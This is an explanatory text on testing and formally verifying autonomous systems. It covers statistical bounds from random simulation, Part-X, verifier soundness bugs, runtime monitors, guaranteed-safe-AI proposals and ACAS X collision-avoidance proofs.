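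In the steam condenser problem, a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs, controls the cooling water. The pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35, and the input can vary only between 3.99 and 4.01. In 2026, no tool that tried the problem found a violation within 1,500 simulations, although FReaK had found one in all ten attempts the year before, after 45 simulations on average.

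## What does it show when a search finds no violation?

FReaK's counterexample for the steam condenser shows that a system can violate a requirement even when many searches find no violation. A failed search can still put an upper limit on how common violations are, but only if its inputs were chosen at random.

### No failures in n random runs

Suppose that each run violates the requirement with the same unknown probability $p$, independently of the other runs. The probability that $n$ runs all pass is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean record has only a 5 percent chance:

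$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; p \approx \frac3n,$$

because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. For 1,500 runs, the limit per attempt in the falsification competition, the bound is 0.2 percent. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty such series of tests would pass without a failure.

The bound does not depend on how many inputs the system has or how large its neural network is. However, a bound ten times lower requires ten times as many runs, which is a serious problem when bounding the probability of rare events such as fatal crashes.

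Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same calculation to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that a fleet's rate is no higher, the fleet would have to drive

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the rate to within 20 percent takes far longer, about 8.8 billion miles if the fleet is as safe as human drivers, because about 96 deaths have to occur first.

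Waymo's robotaxis had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by March 2026, and *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) gives a figure of 271 million for September. That is close to 275 million, but the calculation applies only if no deaths occurred during those miles, and the most severe category on Waymo's safety page combines deaths with serious injuries. Waymo also advises against using a national average as the benchmark, because crash rates vary by location.

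Much less driving is enough for that combined category. Human drivers in the same areas have 0.23 such crashes per million miles, so 13 million miles without one would bring the upper bound down to their rate. Waymo's figures up to March imply about three such crashes, compared with about 50 for human drivers over the same distance. With three crashes, the upper bound is about $7.75/n$ instead of $3/n$, which gives 0.035 crashes per million miles, less than a sixth of the human rate.

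These miles provide no evidence about conditions they did not include. A car that crashed once in every thousand miles of driving in snow could have no crashes in Phoenix. Waymo notes that its cities have no significant snow, and Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads.

The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who considers Kalra and Paddock's conclusion right but points out that it assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". If a software update changes how the car drives, miles from before the update count only if there is a further argument that the update did no harm. In the same mailing-list discussion, Ladkin (2025) points out that aerospace researchers had published similar work almost 25 years earlier. Ladkin also quotes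 Phil Koopman, who calls Kalra and Paddock's paper dated because researchers have since explored many limits of such calculations.

### Why the bound does not apply to guided search

A guided search chooses each input based on earlier scores, so its runs are neither independent nor equally likely to fail. If hill climbing gets stuck, it may run 1,500 simulations on nearly identical inputs, which together reveal little more than a single simulation would. The formula would still give 0.2 percent, but the number would be meaningless.

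The formula would be just as misleading for successful searches. The language model that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used typically broke six requirements with its first simulation, but it did not choose inputs at random, so this does not mean that most inputs violate those requirements.

*Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) explains that the way guided methods choose samples makes them fast but also makes it hard to draw conclusions when they find nothing. One could measure a tool's success rate on systems with known violations. Suppose it finds them in 80 percent of attempts, and engineers initially put the probability of a violation at 50 percent. After one failed attempt, that probability falls to 17 percent. But this assumes that an unknown violation is as easy to find as the known ones, which nobody can check in advance.

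### Part-X and the size of the violating region

Ψ-TaLiRo's method Part-X tries to combine guided search with a probabilistic bound. It divides the input space into boxes and fits a Gaussian process to the robustness values in each box. This statistical model predicts the values for untested inputs, with a range of uncertainty around each prediction. Part-X classifies a box as safe if the whole range is above zero throughout the box, and as violating if the whole range is below zero throughout. It divides the remaining boxes again and simulates more inputs there. It then uses the fitted models to estimate what share of the input space violates the requirement.

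Pedrielli and colleagues tested this on the F16 ground-collision problem. They ran Part-X 50 times from each starting altitude, with up to 5,000 simulations per run:

| Starting altitude (feet) | Runs that found a violation | Lowest score | Estimated violating share, per million | 95% upper bound, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 | −38.5 | 687 | 702 |
| 2,338 | 35 | −0.45 | 4.9 | 12.0 |
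| 2,338.4 | 4 | −0.04 | 3.3 | 9.3 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 | 0.06 | 3.1 | 8.8 |
| 2,350 | 0 | 11.6 | 0.004 | 0.05 |

At 2,338.4 feet, none of 250,000 uniformly random samples violated the requirement. By the $3/n$ rule, this limits the violating share to 12 in a million, which is consistent with the violations that Part-X found. Raising the aircraft by another 0.1 feet hardly changes Part-X's estimate of that share, although Part-X then finds no violations. Its estimate therefore includes inputs whose predicted score is too close to zero to classify as safe or violating.

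The violating share differs from the probability that a violating input exists, though Pedrielli and colleagues suggest interpreting it that way. At 2,338.4 feet, Part-X found a violating input, so that probability is 1, but the estimated share is about three in a million.

### A requirement that Part-X could not break

The 2026 competition shows why the difference matters. Requirement CC4 concerns the last two of five cars driving in a line:

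$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,65]}\,\mathbf{F}_{[0,30]}\,\mathbf{G}_{[0,5]}\,(y_5-y_4\ge 8).$$

One requirement in the competition is that, at every moment of the first 65 seconds, a period of at least 5 seconds with a gap of 8 or more must begin within the next 30 seconds. Part-X found no violation in ten attempts. Khandait and colleagues report Part-X's 95 percent upper bound on the share of inputs that violate the requirement as 0.00E+00, which is zero to the printed precision. But CRLFal and ForeSee each found violations in eight of ten attempts, and the competition's checking program confirmed them.

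Both results can be right, because the bound concerns the volume of violating inputs. In the fixed input format, an input consists of 40 numbers, 20 for throttle and 20 for brake. A region that spans half the range of every number covers only $2^{-40}$ of the space, about one part in a trillion. Such a region could contain infinitely many violations, and its share of the space would still round to zero. The share of violating inputs is unlikely to be exactly zero, since slightly changing an input that clearly violates the requirement will usually give another violation.

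Random testing supports a much weaker claim. It found no violation of CC4 in ten attempts of 1,500 simulations each, so with 95 percent confidence at most 0.02 percent of inputs violate the requirement. This bound is also consistent with the violations other tools found, and it doesn't need a fitted model.

Other results give reason to doubt Part-X's bound. In the fixed format, random testing needed 74 simulations on average to break AT52, the second-gear version of AT51, so roughly 1.3 percent of inputs violate it. Part-X also broke it in all ten attempts, but its printed upper bound is zero. The same happened with CCx, another requirement on the line of cars. For AT52, the bound is wrong, because the violating region is not tiny enough to explain a bound of zero.

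The way the model is fitted may explain the result for AT52. Pedrielli and colleagues estimate the variance of the Gaussian process from the differences between the observed scores and their estimated mean. If every simulated input in a box has the same score, the variance is zero, and the model predicts that score everywhere in the box with certainty. Suppose the score is 1 except in an interval covering a thousandth of the range, where it is −1. Twenty random simulations would very probably all score 1. The model would then put the violating share at zero, while the exact calculation behind the $3/n$ rule would give an upper limit of 14 percent. The scores of the gear requirements have plateaus, so the same thing could have happened with AT52.

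Pedrielli and colleagues prove error bounds for Part-X, but the proofs assume that the parameters of the Gaussian process are known and that the model passes cross-validation, which checks its predictions against runs held back from fitting.

For the steam condenser with a recurrent neural network controller, in the fixed input format, Part-X found no violation and gave a 95 percent upper bound of 0.0027 percent on the share of inputs that violate the requirement. Random simulation also found no violation in 15,000 runs, which supports a bound of only 0.02 percent. Part-X's bound is about seven times tighter because it relies on a fitted model, so the bound from random simulation is safer to use.

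### Estimating the probability of a failure

Statistical model checking uses random runs to estimate how likely a violation is. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability, with a chance of at most $\delta$ of a larger error, it is enough to simulate

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

runs. For an error of one percentage point and 95 percent confidence, that is 18,445 runs, whatever the system.

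A sequential test can stop sooner if engineers only need to choose between two values. Suppose they want to know whether a robot crashes with probability 0.001 or 0.01 per run, and accept a 5 percent risk of error either way. After each run, they update the likelihood of the results under 0.001 divided by their likelihood under 0.01. A safe run multiplies this ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and a crash multiplies it by 0.1. The engineers accept the lower probability when the ratio reaches 19 and the higher one when it falls to 1/19. Without a crash, the test ends after 326 runs, and a single crash adds about 254 runs.

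Random simulation needs a probability for everything the model leaves open. For the delivery robot with the unreliable camera, the worst-case crash probability was 0.19. A simulation that picks the fast and the slow approach equally often would estimate about 0.096, because it averages the two approaches, while the controller might always choose the worse one.

For rare failures, most random runs are wasted. The slow robot crashes only if its camera misses the wall three times in a row, each time with probability 0.1, so a thousand simulations contain one crash on average. Importance sampling makes failures more frequent in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. If we raise the probability of a miss to 0.5, one run in eight ends in a crash. Each crash then counts not as 1 but as

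$$\left(\frac{0.1}{0.5}\right)^3 = 0.008,$$

and the average is $\tfrac18\times0.008 = 0.001$, the correct probability. With a thousand runs, the typical error falls from about 100 percent of the true value to about 8 percent. Ordinary simulation would need more than 140,000 runs to do as well.

The correction requires both the original and the altered probabilities. Most guided searches do not provide the probability of choosing each input, so engineers cannot correct their results this way. Importance sampling can also make an estimate worse if it concentrates on the wrong cause. If engineers make camera misses more frequent but brake failures much less frequent, a thousand runs may contain no brake failure, and the estimate will usually be too low.

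### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction bounds the score or error of the next case without assuming a particular shape for the distribution. Suppose we simulate a controller in 99 randomly drawn situations and record the robustness value of each run. If the next situation comes from the same source, its robustness value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls below the fifth-lowest of the 99 recorded values with probability at most 5 percent. If that fifth-lowest value is 0.8, the next run meets the requirement by a margin of at least 0.8 with probability at least 95 percent.

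This assumes that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 scores is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Successive camera frames from one drive usually aren't, because each resembles the one before, so a whole drive should count as one case. Exchangeability also fails if engineers record the scores in summer and use the controller in winter, or if they retrain the controller after looking at the scores. The inputs of a guided search aren't exchangeable either, because the search chooses later inputs based on earlier scores.

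The guarantee is an average over possible sets of recorded runs, so a positive lowest score among the 99 does not show that the controller fails at most 1 percent of the time. A controller that fails in 3 percent of situations still has about a 5 percent chance of passing all 99 runs. To be 95 percent confident about this particular controller, we need the $3/n$ bound again, which puts its failure rate at no more than about 3 percent.

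Researchers have also used the idea inside a search. Pedrielli and colleagues describe an earlier method that uses conformal regression to estimate the highest and lowest scores in each part of the input space. The method then discards each part, keeps it as safe or divides it further, with a probabilistic guarantee for each decision. Pedrielli and colleagues object that users must supply the sampling distribution, which can affect how well the method works.

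### The distribution behind the number

The main argument for statistical evidence is that it works for any system engineers can simulate. A series of 1,500 random runs without a violation gives the same 0.2 percent bound for a full driving simulator with cameras and a very large network as for the small controllers that closed-loop verifiers can handle, although each run of the larger system may take much longer.

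The main argument against estimating a violation rate from random tests is that the result depends on an input distribution that someone has to choose. In the falsification competition, random testing draws throttle and brake values uniformly, which is convenient but unlike the way people drive. It produced no violation of the AT1 speed limit in 15,000 runs, so at most 0.02 percent of these random inputs violate it. A driver who holds the throttle fully open for 20 seconds violates it every time. If one trip in a hundred began like that, the violation rate would be 1 percent, at least fifty times the rate for the random inputs.

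Testing each condition separately reduces this dependence. If a car passes 1,500 random runs each in dry weather, rain and fog, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.2 percent for each condition and for any mixture of the three. The confidence that all three bounds hold is lower than for a single bound, but still at least 85 percent. These bounds don't cover snow, which would need its own 1,500 runs.

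## What can still go wrong after a proof?

A proof about a car depends on a model of the car, a requirement, and a program that checks the model against the requirement. The car can still crash if the model is inaccurate, if the requirement leaves out the hazard, or if the program checked them incorrectly.

### The model differs from the machine

The same network gets opposite verdicts on one ARCH-COMP problem, which requires a pendulum to lean no further than 57 degrees between 0.5 and 1 second after the start. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each verified this requirement in under five seconds. They model a controller that reads the pendulum's state every 0.05 seconds and holds its torque constant between readings.

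immrax instead assumes that the torque follows the state continuously. In that model, Sasaki and colleagues report, a pendulum that starts at the largest permitted angle and speed is still outside the limit after half a second, so the controller violates its requirement. Both verdicts are right about their own model.

It may seem odd that a controller fails because it reacts faster, but a system with one variable shows how this can happen. Let $x$ start at 1 and change at the rate $u=-x$, and require $x$ to be at most 0.55 after half a second. If the controller holds its first command of −1 for the whole half second, $x$ falls to 0.5. If the command follows $x$ continuously, it weakens as $x$ falls, and $x$ only gets down to

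$$e^{-0.5}\approx 0.61.$$

The held command meets the requirement because it is out of date. A similar effect may help the pendulum. But holding a command for too long makes the system unstable. Over a period of $T$ seconds, $x$ becomes $(1-T)\,x$, so with $T=2.5$ its size grows by half in every period, although the continuous version always settles.

Real controllers usually run on computers that take samples, so the three proofs use the more realistic model. But if engineers later install a faster computer and run the same network more often, the old proof no longer applies, even though the network is unchanged. The pendulum's motion moves closer to immrax's model, and at a high enough rate it must violate the requirement too. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) cites the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the fatal Uber crash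 in Arizona as warnings against assuming that a system stays safe after a small modification.

### The verifier makes a mistake

Most network verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. A computer that keeps three significant digits would calculate (1000 + 4) + 4 as 1000, because each 4 disappears in the rounding, and 1000 + (4 + 4) as 1010. The exact answer is 1008. Real computers keep more digits, but a network adds up thousands of numbers, and the order of the additions depends on the software and the processor.

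In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that floating-point errors can invalidate a proof. They used small image classifiers and MIPVerify, a verifier meant to give exact answers. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove that no permitted change to the pixels alters the label. Then they took the permitted image closest to receiving a different label and made random changes of at most 0.0000002 to its pixel values, which range from 0 to 1.

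They tried this with 64 images and five standard ways of computing the network's convolutions. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a permitted image that the network labelled differently, although MIPVerify had ruled this out. The number of failures depended heavily on how the software computed the convolutions. Winograd convolution, a fast method, accounted for 32 of the 82 failures, and matrix multiplication on a graphics processor for only 8.

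Over-approximation gave some protection. CROWN, which computes looser bounds, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the darkened ones, so it made no false claims about the darkened images. Jia and Rinard could still mislead it with a network they designed for the purpose.

A verifier can allow for its own rounding by always rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that these bounds are correct for the network computed in exact arithmetic, but not necessarily for the network as a particular computer runs it. They tested well-known verifiers on networks built to behave differently in different computing environments, and every verifier wrongly approved some of them. Interval bounds do cover the deployed network if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding and order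 of operations as the onboard computer. This only works if the computer always adds in the same order, and many graphics processors don't.

Another solution is to restrict weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed step sizes. If the steps are coarse enough, rounding to the nearest multiple removes the differences between implementations. Verifying a slightly larger set of inputs than necessary also helps in practice, but Jia and Rinard, who describe both approaches, stress that it provides no guarantee.

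Rounding rarely matters for a controller with a smooth output. An error of a ten-millionth in a commanded acceleration shifts a car by roughly a micrometre in 5 seconds. Rounding matters more when a network picks the highest of several nearly equal scores, or when an outsider supplies the network and wants it to pass verification.

Programming errors can be much larger than rounding errors. They are also hard to notice, because a false proof looks like a success on a problem that other tools couldn't solve. To expose such errors, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*, which contains 26 small networks with known counterexamples. They trained each network to mislabel chosen inputs but resist attacks everywhere else. This produced 206 counterexamples that strong search methods could not find. A tool has a bug if it reports a proof for any problem that has one of these counterexamples.

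Two leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, gave false proofs for all ten problems on two of the networks when they used one of their two ways of splitting a problem. The cause was an error in auto_LiRPA, a library that both tools use. For layers that average neighbouring values, the library calculated bounds as if the averaging windows lay side by side. When the windows overlapped, the bounds were wrong and the library gave no warning. Its developers have since corrected this. Because both tools used the same library, their agreement was not independent confirmation. CROWN-Reach, the closed-loop tool, also builds on auto_LiRPA.

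A third tool, the 2023 version of Marabou, falsely verified 90 percent of the problems on one small vision transformer and all of the problems on another. In that year's competition, it had reported proofs for every problem in a transformer benchmark, and no tool found a counterexample to any of them. Its developers suspect the fault lies in its connection to an outside solver, but Zhou and colleagues say the specific cause remains unknown.

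The network competition discourages careless claims by awarding 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for an incorrect one, according to Kaulen and colleagues. Until 2025, however, the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed a limit by a small tolerance. If an output must stay below 0.5 and its true maximum is 0.49995, one tool could prove the requirement while another reported a violation, and the rules would accept both answers. Ladner and colleagues explain that in 2026 the input had to satisfy its limits exactly. A counterexample whose output fell short of a violation by up to 0.0001 still earned points, but it no longer counted as evidence against another tool's proof.

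A more thorough remedy is to have the verifier output its proof so that a small, separate program can check it, as the proof checker Rocq checked Claude's proofs about software. Some neural network verifiers can do this, but Zhou and colleagues note that the technique is tied to particular tools.

### The hazard is missing from the theorem

Even a correct proof about accurate equations can miss the event that causes a crash. Fulton and colleagues identify three assumptions behind most proofs about physical systems:

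1. The system already knows the relevant facts about its surroundings, such as the position of each obstacle, at least within some error bound.
2. Its designers know every action that the system and everyone around it might take.
3. The equations of motion predict the effects of those actions accurately enough.

Their example is the braking car from the dL proof, with a stop sign as the obstacle. In the proof, the controller is given the sign's position $m$. A real car has to find the sign in a camera image, and if it doesn't, the controller has no $m$ to brake for. Zheng and colleagues describe the same failure for a planner that reasons about a list of detected objects. If the list omits a pedestrian, the vehicle can hit that person even when the planner's reasoning contains no errors.

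Fulton and colleagues tried to connect images to a proved safety rule in a system called FOSSIL, tested on the video game Road Runner. FOSSIL finds the dangerous objects, a car and a coyote, by comparing each frame with stored pictures of them, then blocks moves that would break the safety rule given their positions. This lets a network learn directly from the screen, including things the rule doesn't mention, such as picking up bird seed. But the safety check would not account for a dangerous object without a stored picture, and Fulton and colleagues acknowledge that FOSSIL does not ensure that the matching is robust.

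The second assumption is just as hard to meet in traffic. A model can leave other drivers' choices open, but it has to include every choice that matters. The cruise control benchmark has no third car that cuts in. If a car pulls in 30 metres ahead when the rule requires 52, the follower immediately breaks the rule, whatever its controller does. If the model allowed such manoeuvres, no controller could be proved to satisfy the rule. Engineers would have to replace the rule, for example with one that requires the follower to restore the gap within a few seconds.

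The rule also covers only the road ahead. A following vehicle that brakes to a standstill on a motorway keeps its distance but may be hit from behind. A person has to find such omissions by thinking about possible accidents, because a verifier checks only the formula it gets.

### Checking the assumptions during operation

The main remedy is runtime assurance, which means checking a proof's assumptions while the system runs and switching to a safe fallback when one fails.

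The check can come from the proof itself. In justified speculative control, a monitor derived from a dL proof limits which actions a learned controller may choose. ModelPlex, a method that Mitsch and Platzer published in 2016, also covers the physics. Suppose that two readings taken $t$ seconds apart give positions $x$ and $x^+$ and speeds $v$ and $v^+$, and that the controller chose acceleration $a$ in between. The readings fit the model if

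$$v^+=v+at,\qquad x^+=x+vt+\tfrac12at^2,\qquad v^+\ge 0,\qquad 0\le t\le\varepsilon.$$

ModelPlex derives such conditions from the dL program and proves that readings that satisfy them correspond to a step of the model. The safety theorem applies to the actual drive as long as the readings satisfy the conditions at every step and the sensors are accurate.

A monitor may still detect a problem too late. Suppose the proof assumes that the brakes slow the car by 5 metres per second squared, but on a wet road they manage only 4. At 20 metres per second, the car starts braking 40 metres from the obstacle, the last point that the proof allows. A tenth of a second later, its speed should be 19.5 metres per second, but it is 19.6. The monitor detects the difference immediately, but the car needs 50 metres in total to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second.

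The monitor might not detect the weak brakes. If the speed sensor can be wrong by 0.1, the monitor has to allow for that error, and the weak brakes then pass the check in every cycle. It is safer to prove the theorem for every braking rate of 4 or more, but the car then has to start braking 10 metres earlier, even on dry roads.

The Simplex architecture adds a backup controller. Zheng and colleagues describe a learned controller that operates the system only while a monitor confirms certain conditions. Otherwise, a simpler, verified controller takes over and might brake, hover or abort a landing.

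This works only if the monitor switches while the simple controller can still keep the system safe. In the example with good brakes, if the monitor waits until the obstacle is 30 metres away, the vehicle hits it at 10 metres per second even though the braking controller works perfectly. The monitor therefore has to check whether the simple controller could still avoid a collision after one more cycle of the learned controller. For complicated systems, some designs check this by running reachability analysis during operation, which has to finish within a fraction of a second.

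A shield lets the learned controller choose actions but blocks individual ones. The delivery robot that braked from 2 metres could crash only if it sped up when it was 3 metres from the wall and moving at a speed of 1. A shield that blocks only that action in that state makes the controller safe. The shield is also less restrictive than the corrected controller, which had to brake in that state.

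To block the choice, the shield has to detect that the wall is 3 metres away. If it relies on a camera that misses the wall one time in ten, it lets through one in ten of the fatal choices. A second sensor with the same error rate reduces this to one in a hundred only if the two sensors fail independently.

Fallbacks also depend on assumptions. Emergency braking is safe only if no one is following too closely, and hovering is safe only if the battery is charged. Two safety rules can also conflict. Suppose a shield must stop a car before an obstacle 50 metres ahead and, to protect the car behind, must never brake harder than 3 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 67 metres to stop at that rate, so every available action breaks one of the rules. The designers have to decide beforehand which rule takes priority.

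A monitor also cannot check every property. According to Zheng and colleagues, some properties depend on hidden physical quantities or future events, and others take too long to evaluate. A monitor may need a threshold that no proof supplies, such as the level of uncertainty at which to switch. Engineers set such thresholds by testing, which Zheng and colleagues stress provides evidence rather than a guarantee.

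It would help if the learned controller stopped proposing unsafe actions. Fulton and colleagues tried penalising FOSSIL for each action that the safety check rejected, but its performance fell and it did not learn to avoid unsafe states. They had more success with a version that learned how its actions affect the game and derived new safety rules from that. These rules were much better than ones based on assumptions made in advance. Fulton and colleagues call the experiments exploratory, and the derived rules depend on the accuracy of the learned model.

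### How far can proof reach?

Some researchers want to apply the same scheme to AI systems far more powerful than a cruise controller. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components: a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect everything around it, a specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model. The British research agency ARIA set up the Safeguarded AI programme to develop this approach, with Dalrymple as its first director.

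Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone can model the physical world well enough for such proofs to be reliable. A proof about a physical event needs correct laws and correct starting conditions. For a braking car, engineers can write down the laws and measure the starting conditions. For an engineered virus spreading through a population, nobody has laws or measurements of comparable quality. A proof about the virus would then apply only to a simplified model, which might leave out the source of the danger.

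Supporters of the approach reply that a world model does not have to be exact. It can leave unknown quantities open, as long as it allows everything that could really happen, and the guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of a certainty. Monitors can also detect when events depart from the model. Leaving a quantity open worked for the braking car, where replacing one braking rate with every rate from 4 upwards made the proof cover wet roads but required 10 more metres.

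A model can usefully include unknown factors only if we know limits on them. Road friction has such limits, but people's reactions to an AI's advice may not. A model that allows every possible reaction is certainly true, but it allows a disaster after any advice, so it can't be used to prove any advice safe. Ruling out some reactions might make a proof possible, but the model might then be wrong. People disagree about whether anyone can find, for a given use of AI, a model broad enough to be true and narrow enough to prove something useful.

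For small, enclosed systems, the evidence favours Dalrymple and colleagues. In open settings, Dickson's objection is strong even for ordinary machines. Seshia and colleagues list modelling the environment among the five main challenges of verified AI. Seshia later co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, so a researcher can recognise this difficulty and still support the approach. Language models have since made proofs much easier to write, as the 180 million lines about open-source libraries show. This helps with the verifier, but it does not establish that a world model is true.

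### Verifying the parts around a foundation model

In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues published a more limited agenda for cars and drones that contain foundation models. They propose verifying the smaller components around the model and the interfaces through which its output reaches them. They do not try to prove the model itself correct, because it is too large and because nobody can specify correct behaviour for an open-ended task.

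Each component gets a contract that lists what it assumes and guarantees. A vision model's contract might guarantee that its distance estimates are wrong by at most 1 metre in daylight. A planner can then subtract 1 metre from every estimate, so that a theorem about the planner holds for the real distance. If the developers replace the vision model, they only have to show that the new one meets the same contract for the proof about the planner to remain valid.

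The interfaces need checking too. A planner that reads 100 feet as 100 metres can satisfy its own contract and still brake far too late. Zheng and colleagues therefore want interfaces to specify units and coordinates, and to pass on uncertainty. If one program reports a 40 percent chance of a pedestrian and the next changes this to "no pedestrian", every later step relies on a false statement.

Combining contracts is harder when they hold only with a certain probability. If the vision model processes ten frames per second and breaks its contract in one frame in a million, the chance of at least one violation in an hour of driving (36,000 frames) can be as high as 3.6 percent. The chance may be lower because errors tend to cluster, but proving this requires knowing how they cluster. Zheng and colleagues list reasoning about such uncertain contracts as an unsolved problem.

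Zheng and colleagues would start with tasks where an independent program can check the result, such as verifying a small guardrail component or a translation from one formal language to another. A foundation model may generate a specification or a monitor, but it is never used to approve its own output. Next, they would combine contracts across a whole system, and then keep the evidence up to date as the system operates. Researchers would try to verify foundation models directly only after that, beginning with small guardrail models and planners for a single domain. Zheng and colleagues regard verifying a general-purpose model as a long-term challenge, and they don't think safe deployment has to wait for it.

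The agenda includes no test of the complete scheme, and its most difficult contract is the one for perception. Someone still has to show that the distance estimates are accurate to within 1 metre on real roads. Zheng and colleagues accept that this will require testing wherever no proof can connect an image to the physical scene. The contract gives testers a precise claim to try to refute, and engineers can use it to decide what a monitor should watch for.

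## What did proof and search each find in aircraft collision avoidance and taxiing?

Researchers have applied both proof and search to ACAS X, a family of systems that advise aircraft on avoiding mid-air collisions. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed it to replace TCAS, the older system on large airliners. The airliner version, ACAS Xa, advises pilots to change or keep their vertical speed. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns. Both are meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

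ACAS X chooses its advice from a table of scores. To compute the table, its designers described an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities. In such a model, the score of advisory $a$ in state $s$ is

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is a large negative number for a near collision and a small negative number for issuing an advisory. In flight, the system picks the advisory with the highest score and interpolates between the table's entries. The small penalty keeps it from interrupting pilots too often, but it also means that the advice with the best score is not always the safest.

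### Which advice is provably safe?

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) examined a prototype of the airliner version in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*. The prototype's table has entries for 648 billion combinations of altitude difference, speeds, distance, direction and previous advisory, so they left it out of the proof. For each advisory, they identified a region of states where following it prevents a near collision, and proved this in KeYmaera X. They then checked whether the table gives each advisory only inside its region.

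Take the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, which is 25 feet per second. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more (8.05 feet per second squared) until reaching that speed. From level flight this takes at most 3.1 seconds, and after $t$ seconds the aircraft has climbed at least

$$25t-38.8\ \text{feet}\qquad(t\ge 3.1).$$

If the other aircraft, the intruder, flies level at the same altitude, the climbing aircraft must gain 100 feet before the two are within 500 feet horizontally. That takes about 5.6 seconds, so at a closing speed of 800 feet per second, the advice is safe only if the intruder is at least 4,940 feet away. If the pilot flies level for 5 seconds before reacting, the minimum distance rises to 8,940 feet.

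*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) condenses the general theorem to

$$(\text{init}\wedge L)\rightarrow\big[\big((\text{advisory};\,?L\;\cup\;\text{skip});\ \text{acc};\ \text{motion}\big)^*\big]\ \text{nocol}.$$

Here $L$ means that the current advisory is safe, and "init" contains simple facts about constants. In each cycle, the system either issues a new advisory that satisfies $L$ or keeps the old one (skip). The pilot then chooses any acceleration that complies with the advisory, and the aircraft move. As with the braking car, the proof relies on an invariant.

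Jeannin and colleagues wrote $L$ in two ways. One version refers to all future times, which made the safety proof easier. The other consists of inequalities about the current state, which a computer can quickly check against the table. They proved the two versions equivalent, so the theorem holds for both.

The check took about eight days on ten computers with 48 processor cores each. The first theorem required each advisory to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever. Of about 196 billion states with no previous advisory, about 15 billion failed, meaning that the table's advice was outside its safe region although another advisory would have been inside. Many of these failures were harmless, because ACAS X often begins with mild advice and strengthens it later. A second theorem therefore accepts advice that a later advisory can still correct. Between 32 million and 899 million states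 failed this test, depending on the assumed reaction times and accelerations. In another 11 to 14 billion states, no available advisory met the conditions.

In some states, the advice itself creates a near collision. In one example, two aircraft 4,000 feet apart approach head-on at a combined 200 feet per second. The aircraft with ACAS X climbs at 33 feet per second, and the intruder, 600 feet higher, descends at 25 feet per second. If neither changes course, they reach the same altitude after about 10 seconds, while still 1,900 feet apart horizontally. When one passes over the other, they are more than 400 feet apart vertically.

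The table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot obeys at once, the aircraft levels off about 68 feet above its starting altitude. The intruder descends to that altitude after 21 seconds, when it is about 260 feet away horizontally. A later advisory could still prevent this near collision, but the first advisory created the need for it. The ACAS X team had independently found the same behaviour through simulation and was correcting it.

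Other advice is wrong in a way that later advice cannot correct. In one state, both aircraft are descending, 300 feet apart vertically, and the table advises a pilot already descending at 2,000 feet per minute to maintain that descent. The strongest descent ACAS X can advise later is 2,500 feet per minute, which is not enough to get clear. An immediate advisory to climb would have worked.

A state that fails the check may still be safe, because the proved conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary. Passing is also limited evidence of safety, because Jeannin and colleagues checked only the table's entries, not the values that ACAS X interpolates between them. They also assumed exact knowledge of both positions and an intruder that never changes its course or vertical speed. In *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2022), Cleaveland, Mitsch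 and Platzer later used hybrid games, in which the intruder can make its own decisions.

### Searching for the likeliest near collision

If an intruder dives at the last moment, no system can prevent a near collision, so a search for any failure at all will return many that hardly ever happen. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, searched for the most likely failure instead. Their method gives each simulated encounter a total reward of

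$$\sum_t\log p_t+\begin{cases}R & \text{if it ends in a near collision,}\\ -d & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $p_t$ is the probability density of what happens in step $t$, $R$ is a fixed bonus and $d$ is the distance at the closest point. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so among encounters that end in a near collision, the likeliest has the highest reward. The distance term guides the search before it has found one, much as the robustness value does in falsification.

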